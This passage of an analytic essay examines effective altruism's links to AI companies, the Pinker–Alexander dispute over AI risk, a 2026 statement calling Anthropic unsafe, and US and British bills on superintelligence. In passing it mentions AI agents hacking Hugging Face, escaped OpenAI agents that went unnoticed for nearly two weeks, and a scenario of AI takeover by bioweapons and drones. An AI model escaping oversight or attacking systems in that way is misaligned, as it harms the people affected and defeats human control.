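Many effective altruists went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, mostly hoping to make AI safer. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, Bankman-Fried invested $500 million in Anthropic, and Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first round of investment. *Time* found deep ties to effective altruism among Anthropic's early staff and funders. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy when it made the OpenAI grant, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025.

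Anthropic co-founders Daniela and Dario Amodei reject the effective altruist label. Daniela told *Wired* in 2025 that "I don't identify with that terminology", and Dario has told interviewers that he isn't a member of the movement. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined the company early, called effective altruism "not a theme of the organization". The movement has no formal membership, so nobody can check these statements as they could check a shareholding. A person can also share most of the movement's worries and friends without belonging to it. Financial and marital ties to the movement are more useful facts for an outsider deciding how far to trust the company's advice.

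Sacks's theory that the warnings are a commercial trick is hard to reconcile with the dates. Alexander points to a 62-page record of a discussion about superintelligence between Dario Amodei, Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when Amodei had no job in technology. In a 2017 interview, Amodei was already worrying about a race in which companies neglected safety. Daniel Kokotajlo also risked losing about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Alexander has shown fairly convincingly that these people believe what they say. But sincere people can still favour rules that happen to suit their employer, and legislators should consider this when they assess each proposed rule.

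### Criticism from the left

Trump's attack was awkward for some of his opponents, who also disliked effective altruism. On the left, Torres and Gebru's writing on TESCREAL had been circulating for years. Futrelle, in *The Nation*, ridicules the president's conspiracy theory but argues that the movement's excesses are far worse than pessimism about AI. Talking Points Memo calls the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism a mix of "absurd and nonsensical ideas" and expresses unease that so many people who predict doom belong to these movements. But it warns readers against concluding from this that "AI is fine".

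That warning is right, and the administration's supporters would benefit from it too. If many of the people raising an alarm share an odd philosophy, outsiders have some reason to give less weight to how many people are raising it, since people in one social circle tend to persuade each other. But outsiders still have to look at the evidence, such as the hacking of Hugging Face by AI agents, which happened regardless of anyone's views on shrimp welfare.

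### Pinker and Alexander

The best-known argument about that evidence began as a quarrel on social media. Steven Pinker had doubted the danger since 2018, and in September 2026 the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined, saying that debates are a bad way to find the truth, and published an open letter instead.

*An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) quotes Pinker's first argument, that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Pinker says people who fear superintelligence instead treat intelligence as a quantity that runs from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine.

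Alexander answers that his argument doesn't depend on anything so ambitious. He says that OpenAI's GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass humans. He reminds Pinker of a 2022 discussion in which GPT-3 couldn't add one trophy to two and Pinker doubted that bigger models would fix such failures. GPT-4 could do the sum, and an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids. Alexander adds that abilities tend to go together in rats and primates, as they do in people. The AI models that translate best are also among the best at forecasting and writing sonnets.

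Alexander has been right, and Pinker wrong, about how capable AI would become. But Pinker's point about experiments still holds. A system that could prove any theorem would still have to test a new drug or a new weapon, and testing takes time and equipment. This affects how quickly an AI could take over and how likely people would be to notice, as Richards and colleagues had also stressed. An AI cleverer than us would not necessarily want us dead, either. Alexander's reply to the first argument removes one reason to think such an AI will never exist, but it does not show what the AI would want.

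*Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker's (2026) long answer that November, criticised the forecasts. Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. He also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI releases biological weapons and then hunts down the survivors with drones. Pinker notes drily that 2027, which Alexander and his co-writers had considered the single most likely year, was about six weeks away, though he grants that their median dates were later. Most people in the scenario die in mid-2030, so an uneventful 2027 would count against the timetable but would not refute the scenario as a whole.

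None of this turns on population ethics, because at Alexander's odds the danger to people now alive would be reason enough to act.

### The November statement

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety issued another statement, calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported on it in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The complaint was that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its promise to pause on its own if necessary. By 24 November they had counted over 1,000 signatures.

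Dario Amodei had signed the same centre's statement on extinction three years before. Pinker signed the new one, as did some accelerationists and the physicist Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute. People who disagree about whether AI will kill everyone evidently agree that a company should keep its promises. But accelerationists might object to a company's warnings about AI rather than to its racing to build it, so the long list of signatories is weaker evidence of a shared policy than it seems.

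### What official texts appeal to

Officials who want to restrict AI have had to give reasons in public. The first broad international text was the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which 28 countries and the European Union supported. In a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a programme to test advanced AI. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed safeguards. That September, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

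| Text | Main grounds |
|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Serious or catastrophic harm, from misuse or loss of control |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, 2025 | National security, public safety, civil liberties and jobs, with existential threats among the things to study |
| Data centre moratorium bill, March 2026 | Job losses and other catastrophic consequences of unchecked AI |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Loss of human control; Americans' security, freedom and lives |
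| British proposal, November 2026 | Human control, elected government and public safety |

Sanders's March bill takes some of its evidence from the industry. Its findings, as set out in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), include Musk's remark that AI is like "summoning the demon" and Dario Amodei's prediction that it could displace half of entry-level office jobs within five years.

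The Ban Act is the clearest test of whether longtermist reasoning has reached legislation, because it goes the furthest. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence, pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and imprison offenders for up to 20 years. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the sponsors' announcement from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, quotes Casar on the "security, freedom, and lives of Americans". It cites the escaped OpenAI agents, which the company took nearly two weeks to notice, and the danger that engineered diseases might kill tens of millions. It also quotes earlier promises by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to stop or pause if their systems became too dangerous. Sanders and Casar present the bill as a way to hold the companies to those promises.

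Sanders has called AI "an existential threat to humanity", and the announcement says that the "future of humanity" can't be left to a handful of oligarchs. That phrase resembles Bostrom's language, but Sanders goes on to say that the American people and people throughout the world must decide that future. His complaint, much like Cremer and Kemp's, is about who gets to choose. When the sponsors published the bill, they warned that superintelligence "could kill countless numbers of people", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026). "Countless" is rhetoric for a very large death toll, and nobody in the announcement uses it in an expected-value calculation.

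A strict follower of maxipok would have trouble supporting the bill, because Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. A longtermist drafting a law would be more likely to ask for a very long pause. The word "permanently" makes much more sense if the bill is meant to protect people now alive and their children from a machine they can't control.

A few of the bill's supporters work at the companies. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who expects "an existential catastrophe for humanity" on the present path. So the vocabulary of existential risk has spread into politics, mostly without the utilitarian calculations. According to the same report, the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

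The main objections to the bill also concern people now alive. Daniel Castro, the president of a technology think tank, warned in a statement from ITIF (2026) that a ban would mean giving up both medical breakthroughs and lower costs for American families. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes a more technical criticism. The bill forbids any system with even one "precursor" trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the first trait listed is the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors themselves say current models have. The bill also defines superintelligence broadly. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the definition covers systems that only match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, a much lower threshold than Bostrom's. If the critics read it correctly,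 the bill would take away tools that people already use, and its supporters would have to show that the danger to people now alive justifies that loss too.

Britain's proposal is milder. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four principles for an international agreement: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve the public good, for instance in science and medicine. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. He also said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape the technology's future.

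Burnham could point to a recent cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry and to technical advice from the government's AI Security Institute. The institute had warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Yudkowsky made the same kind of argument from ignorance in 2008, but this one comes from a government laboratory that tests the systems. The argument doesn't require an estimate of the probability of extinction. Neither it nor Burnham's four principles specify how much safety would be enough.

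Future generations do appear in some official texts, such as the Declaration on Future Generations, which the members of the United Nations adopted in September 2024. It commits them to protecting the interests of people not yet born. The declaration reads more like Ord's partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn than like Bostrom's calculations about future lives. A government could honour it by looking after the climate and the public finances, and nothing in it implies that the interests of the unborn might outweigh those of everyone alive.

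The arguments campaigners publish don't always reveal their motives. Longtermist donors paid for some of the research and lobbying behind these proposals, and a campaigner who privately cares most about $10^{16}$ future lives has good reason to talk to a senator about bioweapons instead. Shulman and Thornley recommended something similar, except that they wanted longtermists to keep their private requests within the same limits as their public ones. It is difficult for outsiders to check whether campaigners have done so, but disclosing who funds congressional fellowships and who helps draft bills would make it easier.
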